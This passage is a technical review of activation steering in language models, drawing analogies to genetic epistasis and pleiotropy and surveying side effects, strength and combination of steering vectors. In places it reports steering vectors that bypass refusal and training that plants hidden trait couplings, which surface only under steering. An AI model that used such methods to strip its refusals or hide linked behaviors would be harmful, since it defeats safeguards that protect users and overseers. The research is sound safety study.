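ORBIT kept most of its effect as the number of personality traits grew, but its effect on tones declined almost as steeply as that of plain addition. The decline for tones may be partly an artifact of the language model used as the judge. The judge gave unsteered text an average score of 3.9 when rating one tone and 5.2 when rating three, although the same five tones were equally represented each time. ORBIT acts at every layer, whereas CAA usually acts at only a few, so better geometry may not fully explain ORBIT's advantage.

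Some combinations may be hard to write. For the concise and expert tones together, ORBIT raised the scores only from 5.75 to 6.38 and from 7.50 to 7.69. The judge's definition of "expert" includes nuanced, in-depth analysis, which is hard to fit into a very short answer.

Kang and colleagues had more success with plain addition. They tested three vectors, one for the language of the reply, one for conciseness and one related to refusal, in four models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. They searched for the best layer and strength for each vector alone, then used those settings when combining the vectors. The language and refusal-related vectors together beat a prompt that asked for the same things in all four models. The language and conciseness vectors together generally did worse than the prompt.

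They suggest that vectors may need to be nearly perpendicular to combine well. The language and conciseness vectors had a slightly positive cosine in the later layers, while the more successful pair's cosine stayed closer to zero. The evidence is thin, as they acknowledge, because all the cosines were small and the study had no strongly overlapping pair to compare. A positive cosine should also, if anything, help both vectors, so it doesn't obviously explain a failure. Separate layers don't seem essential either. The refusal-related and conciseness vectors shared a layer in every model, and adding all three vectors still beat the corresponding prompt on average.

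You can't tell from the cosine between two vectors whether they interact in the geneticist's sense. Suppose the concise vector raises a conciseness score by 2 and the expert vector lowers it by 1. If the two together raise it by 1, their effects conflict, but there is no epistasis because the effects add. Suppose instead that an outcome is the product of two coordinates, both of which start at zero. Pushing either coordinate up by 1 changes nothing, but pushing both gives an outcome of 1. The two pushes are perpendicular, and their whole effect comes from the interaction. To tell conflict from interaction, a developer has to measure every targeted trait under each vector alone and under their sum.

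*Interactions between crosscoder features* found a similar limit for cosines. Feature pairs with high cosines were mostly near-duplicates, while the interaction score also identified pairs with quite different meanings.

### Behaviors that move together

Steering toward one behavior can bring out another. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) created such links deliberately. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,000 documents about a fictional character with two unrelated habits, mixed with ordinary web text. One character, Ducky, explains science in the style of a rubber duck and discourages people from having friends. After this training, the model showed neither habit in its own answers to test questions.

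Hahm and colleagues then built a steering vector for the first habit and added it. The model began to discourage friendships as well, in up to 70% of its answers. For two other characters, the second habit appeared in up to 60% and 90%. Steering the original model, which had not read the documents, never produced the second habit.

Overlap between the two directions doesn't explain this. Hahm and colleagues removed the second habit's direction from the steering vector, and the second habit still appeared in as many as 60% to 80% of answers. Each figure is the highest from a search over many layers and strengths, and each appears to rest on only ten test questions. Small differences between the figures therefore mean little, but a rise from zero in all three cases is hard to dismiss, even though the second habit appeared only within limited ranges of layer and strength.

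Hahm and colleagues found that links can form a chain in a further experiment, which used fine-tuning on example answers instead of steering. Some of the documents linked the rubber-duck style with discouraging friendships, and others linked discouraging friendships with recommending whisky, but none mentioned both the duck style and whisky. After fine-tuning on the duck style alone, the model recommended whisky in 64% of its answers to relevant questions. The figures for the other two characters were 71% and 100%.

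A geneticist would call this pleiotropy that depends on the background. The intervention has a side effect in models with one training history and not in others, and the unsteered behavior does not reveal it. No one knows how many such links ordinary training data create. Hahm and colleagues cite earlier work in which training a model to be warmer also made it more sycophantic, so some probably arise without anyone deliberately creating them.

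### How many combinations to test

In yeast, about 4% of gene pairs interact, and the interacting partners cluster by function. A large project with robots can test nearly all pairs. A smaller share of triples interact, but there are too many triples to test them all, so geneticists have to sample.

A neural network can have a similar number of combinations to test. Kendiukhov removed each of the 4,065 active features in one layer of Geneformer, one at a time, and traced the effects in 20 cells, which took 17.7 hours. Those features form 8.3 million pairs and 11 billion triples. At the same speed, testing the pairs would take about four years and the triples more than 5,000. More computers would make the pairs feasible, but the results would cover only 20 cells and one layer of one small model.

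A developer who cares about one steering vector needs only 4,065 combinations to test it against each feature, about as much work as removing every feature once. Testing it against every pair of features raises the number back to 8.3 million.

Whether such a search would find most of the important interactions depends on how sparse they are, and the evidence from networks is mixed. Erramilli's additive model of refusal left less than 2% of the variance unexplained, while Tzanakakis and colleagues needed pairwise terms for rows they had picked for their unusually large activations. Neither study sampled components at random, so there is no counterpart yet to the 4% figure from yeast. A random sample of a few thousand pairs, with repeated measurements to estimate the rate of false alarms, would be enough for a first estimate of how common interactions are.

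A moderately large set of vectors is likely to include some that interact, even if interactions are rare. Ten vectors make 45 pairs and 120 triples. If 4% of pairs interacted, as in yeast, and did so independently, the chance of at least one interacting pair would be 84%. If one in 650 triples interacted, again independently, the chance of at least one interacting triple would be about 17%. Testing all the pairs and triples is practical, but ten vectors have 1,023 possible combinations, each of which may need testing on many prompts.

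Most developers will use only a few of those combinations, and they should test exactly those, at the strengths they intend to use. A test of the complete combination includes every interaction among its vectors, while tests of smaller subsets may miss some. The DNABERT-2 result is a reason not to extrapolate from tests at reduced strength. If the complete combination fails, testing the vectors separately and in pairs is still useful for finding which one is responsible.

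## Strength of the intervention and its side effects

Coefficients alone are not enough to compare the strength of two steering interventions. The size of the change also depends on the steering vector's length, and the effect of that change depends partly on the length of the residual stream vector it is added to.

### Relative strength

Relative strength is the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the residual stream at that layer:

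$$\eta = \frac{|\alpha|\,\lVert v\rVert}{r_L}, \qquad r_L = \text{average of } \lVert h_L\rVert \text{ over unsteered tokens.}$$

*Look Before You Steer* (2026) gives stream lengths of about 75 at layer 22 of a 2-billion-parameter model and about 188 at layer 24. An added vector of length 15 would have a relative strength of 0.20 at layer 22 but 0.08 at layer 24. Stream length also grows with model size, but researchers usually report coefficients in raw units, as *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) points out. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales the added vector to the length of the stream at each token, which keeps the relative strength the same at every position.

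Steering at the same relative strength can have different effects at different layers. The coefficients in *Look Before You Steer* appear to be multiples of the residual stream vector's length. If so, the relative strength was the same at layers 22 and 24. But the steered text became incoherent at layer 24, which the paper attributes to the added vector's greater absolute length there.

The right dose also depends on whether the model is used in chat or as an agent. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) steered models both in ordinary chat and as agents that use tools over several turns. Gemma-3-12B reached half of its maximum effect at a coefficient of about 2,320 in chat and 1,434 as an agent, or 62% of the chat dose. Llama 3.1 8B needed a 21% higher dose as an agent than in chat, though this difference is no longer statistically clear without the highest doses. Changes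 in stream length don't explain these shifts.

A shift in dose can look like a change in how effective the vector is. For a vector that bypasses refusal in Qwen2.5-7B, the effect in the agent setup was 2.6 times that in chat at one coefficient and 0.87 times at another. Someone who tested only one coefficient could have concluded that agents amplify steering or weaken it, depending on the coefficient.

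### Behavior-capability frontiers

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, published in November, measured how strongly developers can steer a model before it gets worse at other tasks. The study used CAA on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and seven behaviors, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. For each behavior, the procedure was:

1. Build the vector, and choose the layer where it changes the behavior most on a set of validation questions.
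2. Try coefficients from −2 to 2, and measure accuracy on three benchmarks of general knowledge, science and common sense.
3. Discard any coefficient that might lower accuracy on any benchmark by more than a set limit, judging by the pessimistic end of a 95% confidence interval. Of the rest, take the one with the largest effect on the behavior.
4. Freeze the layer and coefficient, then test the behavior and the benchmarks again on new questions.

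The behavior-capability frontier is Raj's term for the largest effect available at each limit. Four models, seven behaviors and two directions of steering make 56 cases per limit. A case survives if the behavioral effect holds on new questions and scores on all three benchmarks stay within the limit.

| Limit on lost accuracy | Cases with any steering | Cases that survived | Share of steered cases | Share of all 56 |
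|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

At the 1-point limit, the procedure set the coefficient to zero in 32 cases because no nonzero coefficient was both useful and acceptable. Of the other 24 cases, 23 kept their effect on the behavior, but only nine passed the benchmarks again.

Limited precision probably accounts for some of these failures. Suppose steering turns 2% of 1,500 answers from right to wrong and another 2% from wrong to right. Overall accuracy is unchanged, but the confidence interval extends about 1 point to each side, so the case would fail a 1-point limit about half the time. Selection also contributes to the failures, since a coefficient may have passed the first time partly by luck. Raj acknowledges that low survival at this limit may reflect uncertainty as well as real losses.

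Limiting losses on the benchmarks also doesn't protect abilities they don't test. With the settings chosen under the 3-point limit, accuracy on grade-school math problems fell by an average of 10.2 points, though the test had only 64 questions, so only 14 of the 56 individual declines were statistically clear. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 6.6% on Wikipedia articles. The prediction loss used to calculate perplexity was closely correlated with relative strength (rank correlation 0.82).

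The same frozen settings gave mixed results in free text. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored answers to 24 prompts per behavior from 0 to 4, with no labels showing which were steered.

| Behavior | Steered away from it | Unsteered | Steered toward it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Steering changed sycophancy as intended, but it increased hallucination by about the same amount in either direction, which looks more like general damage than control. These averages also omit some of the worst failures. When Raj steered Llama 3.1 away from refusal, the model failed to finish its answer to 7 of the 24 prompts, even with a limit of 4,096 tokens.

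### Steering compared with prompting

CAA is a simple method, and newer ones might do less damage. *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, from October 2026, compared 23 methods on the Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, with prompting and fine-tuning as baselines. Its test suite, SteerScope, has 15 metrics. One measures how clearly the text expresses the target concept, eleven measure side effects, and three measure how well the effect transfers to other languages and how much it depends on the training data.

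Most adjustable methods had larger side effects when they expressed the concept more strongly. A-PSR, which learns a vector and adjusts its strength at each token, raised concept expression in the larger model by 1.30 on a scale of 0 to 2, but it also worsened the eleven side-effect metrics by an average of 12% of their range. Any activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also did more damage overall.

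That result doesn't depend much on how one weights the side effects. Another method beat prompting on both expression and side effects in fewer than 0.2% of a million random weightings of the eleven metrics, and in 8% to 11% when most of the weight fell on a few metrics. But the task suits prompting, because the methods only had to work content related to a concept into an answer, which is easy to request in words. The 500 concepts came from descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features. Honesty, or refusal when a user argues back, might be harder to get with a prompt.

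The study tested unfamiliar prompts by building its interventions in English and applying them to questions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows changes in scores from the unsteered 2-billion-parameter model, on scales of 0 to 2. The English result comes first, followed by the average for the other languages. The difference-of-means vector is similar to CAA, and FLAS moves the activations in several learned steps.

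| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance to the question | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.05 |
| FLAS | 1.06 → 0.47 | 0.67 → 0.57 | 0.15 → 0.28 |

Most methods kept their gain in expression in the new languages, although FLAS lost more than half of it. Of the 13 methods with a large enough effect to compare, 11 reduced relevance more in the new languages, and 9 reduced fluency more. The side effects of the difference-of-means vector more than doubled, which a developer would have missed by checking only that the vector still worked.

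### Side effects and pleiotropy

Geneticists call a gene's influence on several traits pleiotropy. For example, in some crosses, mice with one working copy of *Chd8* differed from controls in seven traits.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) similarly surveyed steering vectors in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They defined 67 behaviors, built a vector for each in three models, and kept the vectors that reliably changed their target behavior (52, 52 and 47). A judge model then scored the steered answers on all 67 behaviors. Between 33% and 50% of the possible side effects were statistically significant, or 22 to 33 per vector. The median significant side effect changed a score by 0.20 to 0.25 on a scale of 1 to 4, compared with about 0.007 for random vectors.

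Many of these side effects are aspects of the same change. A single pattern, mostly a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64% of the variation. Similarly, a gene that makes a mouse smaller will change its weight, its length and how much it eats. A count of affected traits therefore depends heavily on how many related traits the experimenter measured.

Two vectors can also have opposite effects on each other's behaviors. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs in which each vector significantly affected the other's behavior, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. The cosine between two vectors is the same whichever one is added, so it can't predict these cases. It explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects.

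Raj steered toward one behavior, measured another, and found a similarly weak link with cosines (a rank correlation of 0.29). All 1,176 of these tests used a relative strength of 0.20, but the side effects still varied with depth. They averaged a change in probability of 0.036 when steering 42% of the way through the model and 0.006 to 0.016 at the other depths. Steering also worked best near 42% in three of the four models, so the layers where a vector works best may be the ones where it affects other behaviors most.

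### Partial and complete loss of a gene's function

Partially reducing a gene's function can show effects that can't be seen when the function is lost completely, such as how an essential gene affects growth. A partial loss isn't always milder than a complete one, as the zebrafish knockdowns showed.

The degree of impairment may also change which other genes a gene interacts with. Xu, Barker and Gu (2018), in *Dynamic epistasis for different alleles of the same gene*, simulated yeast metabolism with 904 genes, reducing the reactions that depend on each gene to between 90% and 0% of normal in steps of 10%. They then combined the mutations in pairs and listed each one's interaction partners. The more two mutations of the same gene differed in severity, the fewer partners they shared, down to an overlap of about 20%. However, the interaction changed sign in only about 1.2% of the gene pairs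 that interacted.

The same study analyzed laboratory data on 43 pairs of mutations, each pair in a single gene, crossed with 3,885 deletions. More than half of the pairs had an overlap below 10%. Imperfect detection lowers the measured overlap. If a screen misses 40% of interactions at random, two mutations with identical partners will share only 43% of the partners found for either one. The observed overlap is much lower, but a mild mutation's interactions may also be too weak to detect, which would make its list of detected partners look different even if the actual partners were the same. Halving the strength of a steering vector could change its apparent interactions in the same way, as it did for the pair of rows in DNABERT-2.

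Velenich and Gore (2013), in *The Strength of Genetic Interactions Scales Weakly with the Mutational Effects*, analyzed about 5.4 million yeast double mutants. They measured growth on a logarithmic scale, on which independent effects add, and used the standard deviation of the interactions as their typical strength. When the effects of both deletions doubled, the typical interaction grew only by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, or 41%. Mutations with small effects therefore had larger interactions, relative to those effects, than mutations with large effects did.

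Relative to the effects themselves, interactions are therefore larger when the effects are small:

| Growth with either deletion alone | Expected growth with both | Typical range | Interaction relative to one deletion's effect (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86–0.95 | 1.03 |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.31–0.43 | 0.33 |

If the interactions followed a bell curve, the double mutant would outgrow both single mutants about one time in six in the first row and one in 900 in the second. Some of the apparent reversals among weak mutations must come from measurement error. This error explained all of the variation when one of the two deletions had no effect, but less than half for strongly harmful deletions.

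The yeast data give reason for caution about interventions with small effects, but a large intervention can have a small effect. A deletion that slows growth by 5% still removes the whole gene. The better comparison is with a vector that has a weak average effect at full strength, and such vectors had more reversals in Braun's datasets. The yeast data don't show what would happen if a developer reduced a strong vector's coefficient.

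### Small coefficients and the linear range

The Taylor expansion gives a reason to think a smaller coefficient is safer. Halving the coefficient halves the first-order effect but quarters the second-order effect. If the intended effect is first-order and the damage is second-order, a smaller coefficient gives more benefit per unit of harm.

This argument works for a model's general ability to predict text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, in a simplified and perfectly trained model, the loss increases in proportion to the square of the coefficient when the coefficient is near zero. Training has already minimized the loss, so a small step in any direction raises it only slightly. In eleven real language models, they found that the loss also followed a U-shape around zero, while the target concept mostly became more frequent along an S-curve.

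Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, found a compatible pattern in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The log-odds of the target concept rose almost linearly at small steering coefficients, then leveled off at larger ones. The models' ability to give coherent, relevant answers was near its best around a coefficient of zero and declined in both directions.

The argument fails for many specific side effects because they are first-order too. Training minimizes the overall loss, not the errors on each benchmark or the level of each trait. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, some weak vectors raised scores on a knowledge test, and reversing them removed the gain or turned it into a loss. Ong and colleagues found that behaviors responded almost linearly to steering over the whole range of strengths that left the text intact. If a vector raises a caution score by 1.0 and lowers a helpfulness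 score by 0.4, then at half the strength it will raise caution by about 0.5 and lower helpfulness by about 0.2, so the side effect will be about as large relative to the intended effect as before.

A small coefficient doesn't correct a reversal either. On the questions where Tan and colleagues found a negative slope, it still shifts the answer in the wrong direction, though by less.

A small linear change can switch a model's behavior if the model is close to a tipping point. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that the effects of steering and of examples in the prompt add up in log-odds, which made it possible to predict when one behavior would overtake another. For example, a vector that adds 0.5 to the log-odds of refusing leaves refusal unlikely if the log-odds start at −3, but makes it the more likely response if they start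 at −0.3.

In other cases, the response isn't linear even for small changes. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) described regions of activation space where small changes hardly affect the output. At the boundaries between regions, small changes can have large effects, and these boundaries become sharper with training and model size. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, gradually rotated activations at an early layer toward different directions in six models. The later layers barely responded at first, then changed much more once the rotation passed a certain angle.

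That angle depended on the direction. By one measure, the most sensitive directions had about 70 times the effect of the least sensitive, so the same relative strength can be negligible for one vector and large for another. These plateaus are flatter when more layers lie between the intervention and the measurement, and the experiments mostly intervened at layer 2. The plateaus may therefore matter less at the middle layers where developers usually steer, which would explain why Ong and colleagues saw nearly straight lines.

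## How far the genetic findings carry over to neural networks

Researchers found the reversals, backups and plateaus in language models by measuring them. Genetics offers a more indirect argument, which someone could apply even to a model that nobody has tested:

1. Cells and neural networks both consist of many parts that affect one another.
2. In cells, the effect of disabling one part often depends on the others.
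3. The effect of a steering vector therefore probably depends on context too.

The first step is true, but dense connections don't guarantee many interactions. In *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system*, Towlson and Barabási (2019) took the wiring diagram of 279 neurons in a roundworm, deleted every possible pair, and calculated how many muscles the worm's touch sensors could still control independently. In about 33,400 of the pairs, deleting either neuron alone made no difference. Deleting both reduced control in only 57 of these, fewer than 0.2%. These are predictions from a wiring diagram, not experiments on worms, and a count of muscles is almost as coarse a measure as survival. Still, a transformer is similar in that its residual stream connects each layer to every later one, but only by addition. The interactions come from normalization, thresholds and attention, so the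 number of connections is a poor guide to how strong the interactions are.

The second step is well supported for knockouts. In most of the large screens, 15% to 32% of mutations acted differently in different backgrounds. There is much less evidence about weaker changes, which are closer to steering.

The third step is to infer something about neural networks from genetics. Tan and colleagues showed directly that a steering vector's effect varies with the question, so we no longer need the analogy to conclude that the effect depends on context. The analogy would be more useful if we could use it to predict something unmeasured, such as how often a vector fails in new contexts. Any such prediction has to account for a large body of genetic evidence that seems to contradict the knockout experiments.

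### Additive variation in populations

Breeders and human geneticists mostly study the genetic differences that already exist in a population. They divide the genetic variance of a trait into an additive part, which can be explained by giving each gene variant a single average effect, and a remainder that comes from interactions. *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits* (Hill, Goddard and Visscher, 2008) reviewed estimates from livestock, laboratory animals and people, and found that the additive part was typically more than half of the genetic variance and often close to all of it.

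Some of their evidence came from twins. Identical twins share all their genetic effects, while fraternal twins share on average half of the additive effects and a quarter of the effects of interactions between pairs of genes. The correlation between identical twins should therefore be twice that between fraternal twins if all the variance is additive, and four times if it all comes from pairwise interactions. Across 86 traits in Australian twins, the average correlations were 0.58 for identical twins and 0.29 for fraternal twins, a ratio of almost exactly two.

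A shared upbringing raises the correlations for both identical and fraternal twins, and can hide interactions. Hill and colleagues thought it unlikely that the effects of upbringing and interactions would cancel out so closely across many traits, but they can for a single trait. *Beneath the surface of the sum*, an essay from theinfinitesimal, gives the example of school performance, with correlations of 0.86 for identical twins and 0.49 for fraternal twins. The standard calculation attributes 74% of the variance to additive effects and 12% to shared upbringing. The same correlations fit 20% additive effects, 35% interactions and 30% upbringing.

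Studies that examine DNA directly avoid this problem, and they have also found few interactions. According to the same essay, a study of 3.6 million people found no evidence of interactions among about 1,000 common variants linked to height. A search in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, found fewer than one significant interaction per trait.

In the closest human counterpart to the mouse experiments, researchers compare carriers of a rare, damaging variant who differ in the rest of their genome. They summarize the rest with a polygenic score, which adds up the small average effects of many common variants. For breast cancer, an increase of one standard deviation in the score multiplied the odds of disease by 1.44 in carriers of a high-risk variant and by 1.57 in other people, a difference well within the margin of error. So the high-risk variant has about the same effect on the odds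 whether the score is low or high. But two people with the same score can have very different variants, so this result doesn't rule out specific modifiers like those in the yeast crosses.

### How an average can hide an interaction

The variance in a population can be mostly additive even when genes interact strongly inside every organism. Suppose two genes each have a common and a rare version, and an organism with one copy of each gene scores 1 if the versions match (both common or both rare) and 0 if they don't. Switching the first gene from its common version to its rare one then changes the score by −1 if the second gene has its common version, and by +1 if it has its rare one.

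Now let each rare version have a frequency of 10%, independently of the other. Of all organisms, 81% have two common versions, 18% have one of each, and 1% have two rare ones. The average score is 0.82, and the variance is 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.1476. The average effect of a rare version is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (+1) = −0.8. A variant with frequency $p$ and average effect $a$ contributes $a^2p(1-p)$ to the additive variance, here 0.0576. The two genes together contribute 0.1152, or 78% of the total. For any frequency $p$, the additive share is

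$$\frac{V_A}{V_G} = \frac{(1-2p)^2}{1-2p(1-p)} .$$

The last column of the table gives Hill and colleagues' results for a similar model of organisms with two copies of each gene.

| Frequency of the rare versions | Average effect of a rare version | Additive share, one copy of each gene | Additive share, two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.8 | 78% | 88% |
| 20% | −0.6 | 53% | 69% |
| 30% | −0.4 | 28% | 43% |
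| 40% | −0.2 | 8% | 14% |
| 50% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The genes work the same way in every row, and only the mix of organisms changes. In natural populations, one version of a gene is usually much rarer than the other, so most genes resemble the top of the table. In a cross between two strains, each parent's version has a frequency of 50%, as in the bottom row. This may help explain why Mullis and colleagues found so many interactions in the offspring of a yeast cross while population studies find so few.

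Hill and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing ordinary maize populations with crosses, where interactions should account for more of the variance, but the results were inconclusive. The additive share also depends on the kind of interaction. In their model of a metabolic pathway, where genes change the size of each other's effects, it was at least 72% even at a frequency of 50%. If a trait is the product of two genes' effects, the calculated additive share is 17% for variants with a frequency of 5% and 80% for those with a frequency of 50%, the opposite trend from the one in the table. Geneticists also disagree about selection. Hemani, Knott and Haley (2013), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Epistasis and the Missing Heritability*, argue that most of the variance that persists under selection is not additive.

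Sackton and Hartl (2016), in *Genotypic Context and Epistasis in Individuals and Populations*, argue that context can matter a great deal for an individual yet hardly show up in a population. A large interaction variance in a population implies strong interactions within its members, but a small one doesn't imply weak interactions. They conclude that population studies, especially of humans, are likely to underestimate how much context matters. *Epistasis Is a Major Determinant of the Additive Genetic Variance* (Monnahan and Kelly, 2015) gives an example from a wildflower, based on 11 pairs of genome locations that affect its flowers. Interactions were abundant and the average effects depended strongly on the genetic background, yet most of the variance was probably additive.

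### The same problem with a steering vector

A steering vector can look nearly additive for the same reason. Suppose the matching answer's lead is 0 on every prompt without steering. A vector raises the lead by 2 logits on 99% of prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other 1%, which share some unusual feature. If a tester steers half the runs, an additive model with one term for the vector and one for the feature explains 96% of the variance in the lead. If the vector instead lowers the lead on 10% of prompts, the additive model still explains 74%. A figure like Erramilli's 98.3% therefore can't rule out reversals in rare contexts.

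When additivity is high, the average effect still usually has the right sign in a typical case. In a simulation, theinfinitesimal tried to lower a trait such as cholesterol in each person by disabling whichever of their variants had the largest average effect. This mostly worked when most of the variance was additive, but when the trait depended on interactions between rare variants, with little additive variance, it often rose instead. In the table above, the average effect has the wrong sign for 10% of backgrounds in the first row and 30% in the third. In the multiple-choice tests of steering, about a third of questions moved the wrong way, which is closer to the third row.

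Hill and colleagues add that if interactions are real, average effects may not hold in a population with different gene frequencies. If the second gene's rare version rose to a frequency of 90%, the average effect of the first gene's rare version would change from −0.8 to +0.8. A vector's average effect could likewise reverse when a model gets a new group of users, even if the vector and the model stay the same.

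### Global epistasis

Context would be less of a problem if one simple property of the background predicted an intervention's effect. In yeast, a strain's fitness sometimes predicts the effect of a mutation. In 2014, Sergey Kryazhimskiy and others reported that beneficial mutations, including the loss of certain genes, helped less in strains that already grew well. In later experiments, harmful mutations tended to do more damage in fitter strains. Geneticists call this dependence on overall fitness global epistasis, as opposed to idiosyncratic epistasis, which depends on particular genes.

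Reddy and Desai (2021), in *Global epistasis emerges from a generic model of a complex trait*, write the effect of mutation $i$ as

$$s_i = a_i + g_i - c_i\,y ,$$

where $y$ is the fitness of the background, $a_i$ is the mutation's additive effect, $g_i$ is the idiosyncratic part, and $c_i$ is the strength of global epistasis. If $a_i$ is 0.10, $c_i$ is 0.5 and $g_i$ is negligible, the mutation adds 0.10 to a strain with a fitness of 0 on this scale, 0.05 to a strain with a fitness of 0.1, and nothing to a strain with a fitness of 0.2. A geneticist could measure the mutation in a few strains, fit a line, and predict its effect in the rest without finding a single modifier.

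Geneticists disagree about whether this is a law of how cells work or a by-product of many specific interactions. In the first view, genes add up to a hidden quantity, and fitness is a curve that levels off as that quantity grows. *Epistatic hotspots organize antibody fitness landscape and boost evolvability* gives a general form of such a model,

$$F = \phi\Big(\sum_i h_i x_i\Big),$$

in which $x_i$ describes the version of gene $i$ (or of one position in a protein), $h_i$ is its effect on the hidden quantity, and $\phi$ is the curve.

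Reddy and Desai defend the second view with an example. Suppose fitness is the sum of 100 interactions, each of which adds or subtracts 1, and a mutation flips the signs of ten at random. In an average strain, with 50 positive and 50 negative interactions, the mutation flips about five of each, and fitness stays about the same. In a fitter strain, with 80 positive and 20 negative interactions, it flips about eight positive and two negative ones, so fitness falls by about 12. A random disturbance lowers fitness more in a fitter strain because more of that strain's interactions are positive.

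Unlike the hidden-quantity view, this account predicts that the more steeply a mutation's effect depends on fitness, the more it will vary around its trend line. In data on 91 yeast mutations, the predicted scatter explained 42% of the differences in actual scatter. Bakerlee, Nguyen Ba and colleagues (2022), in *Idiosyncratic epistasis leads to global fitness-correlated trends*, then built all 1,024 combinations of ten yeast mutations and measured them in six environments. They found the trends, but these came from specific interactions between mutations.

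Even a single interaction can look like diminishing returns on a graph of effect against background. In the first worked example of epistasis, the effect of A was +2 when the outcome without A was 0, and −1 when B had raised that outcome to 1. Diaz-Colunga, Skwara and colleagues (2023) point out in *Global epistasis on fitness landscapes* that a falling line appears even if every genotype has a random fitness, because a mutation can only lower the fitness of the fittest genotype and only raise that of the least fit. The average slope in such a random landscape is −1, and background fitness accounts for about half of the variation in effects.

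A pattern that arises as a by-product can still be useful for prediction. In *Environment-independent distribution of mutational effects emerges from microscopic epistasis*, Ardell, Martsul and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of about 100 mutations in 42 yeast strains and six environments. The relationship between a mutation's effect and the strain's fitness was almost the same in every environment, but the fitness at which most mutations switched from helpful to harmful differed between environments.

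But the pattern has many exceptions. *Mutational robustness changes during long-term adaptation in laboratory budding yeast populations* reports many mutations whose effects rose with background fitness and many whose effects fell. Reddy and Desai expect a consistent downward trend only when a mutation has many independent interactions and its partners don't have large effects of their own. If a few partners dominate, the mutation's effect can either rise or fall with background fitness.

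### A model's unsteered tendency

In a language model, the counterpart of background fitness would be how strongly the model shows the behavior before steering. When the outcome is a probability, this baseline predicts part of the effect. This follows from the hidden-quantity model, where the logits are the hidden quantity and their conversion to probabilities is the curve. Measuring the effect in logits removes the part of the pattern that comes from the curve.

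The remaining context dependence doesn't seem to come from the baseline alone. The original corrigibility vector had a much smaller effect under an opposing system prompt, although the baseline was nearly the same. Hahm and colleagues' vectors brought out a second habit only in the models trained on the documents, even though neither they nor the other models had shown it before steering. A weaker relationship between baseline and steering effect could still hold on average, and comparing each question's steerability with its unsteered lead would be one way to look for it.

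Such a comparison can easily mislead. In the limit that Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe, a large coefficient makes the steered output the same for every prompt. The effect then falls by exactly as much as the unsteered lead rises, so the graph is a line with a slope of −1, which shows only that the vector has overridden the prompt. Chance can also create a negative slope when a tester estimates the baseline from a few sampled answers, because unsteered answers that happen to score too low make the vector's effect appear too large. Using one set of unsteered answers for the baseline and another to calculate the effect avoids this error.

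Reddy and Desai's argument also concerns a trait that selection has already raised. The nearest equivalent in a language model is the ability to predict text, which training improves directly. Many steered traits, such as brevity or warmth, aren't near any maximum, so there is less reason to expect the same pattern. If global epistasis exists in language models, it is more likely to affect how much steering damages general ability than how much steering changes the target behavior.

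### Where organisms and networks differ

Two mice from one inbred strain are never quite identical, so geneticists have to compare groups. A developer, by contrast, can run a model twice from the same state, with and without a steering vector, and the difference in logits is the vector's effect on that prompt. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that experiments of this kind usually support claims about an average over a set of prompts, not about what would have happened on one particular prompt. A developer can easily check a claim about one prompt by running it with and without the vector, but the vector's effect on untested prompts remains uncertain. Exact repetition therefore makes context dependence easier to detect but doesn't make it less common.

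Full access to activations and gradients should make neural networks easier to control than organisms. Geneticists need large crosses to find modifiers, and *Beyond Mendel* notes that biologists still know very little about which processes buffer an organism against disturbance. In a network, a developer can calculate the slope and curvature along a steering vector for every test prompt, or replace one layer's activations at a time to find where an effect reverses. Developers have mostly not used this advantage so far, since the known predictors of successful steering apply to whole behaviors and not to single prompts.

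A gene is a physical stretch of DNA, whereas a steering vector is an estimate from examples that someone chose. Joshi and colleagues explain that if sentiment and topic always change together in the examples, the estimate can't separate them. They add that standard scores for how well a description fits a feature can be high even for random structure. Because some vectors will partly represent the wrong property, such as an answer letter, steering should produce more reversals than knockouts do. However, a gene's "function" also depends on the experiment, and *Beyond Mendel* notes that a search for what a gene does almost always turns up several answers. Network researchers can also choose features that interact less, as the crosscoder study did.

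A gene knockout removes something the organism normally has, and similar losses occur in natural populations. Adding a steering vector can push a model into a state that no ordinary text would produce, and training did not shape how later layers respond to such states. This is more like activating a gene in a tissue where it is normally inactive than like knocking one out. The effects should become harder to predict as the coefficient grows, until the vector overwhelms the prompt.

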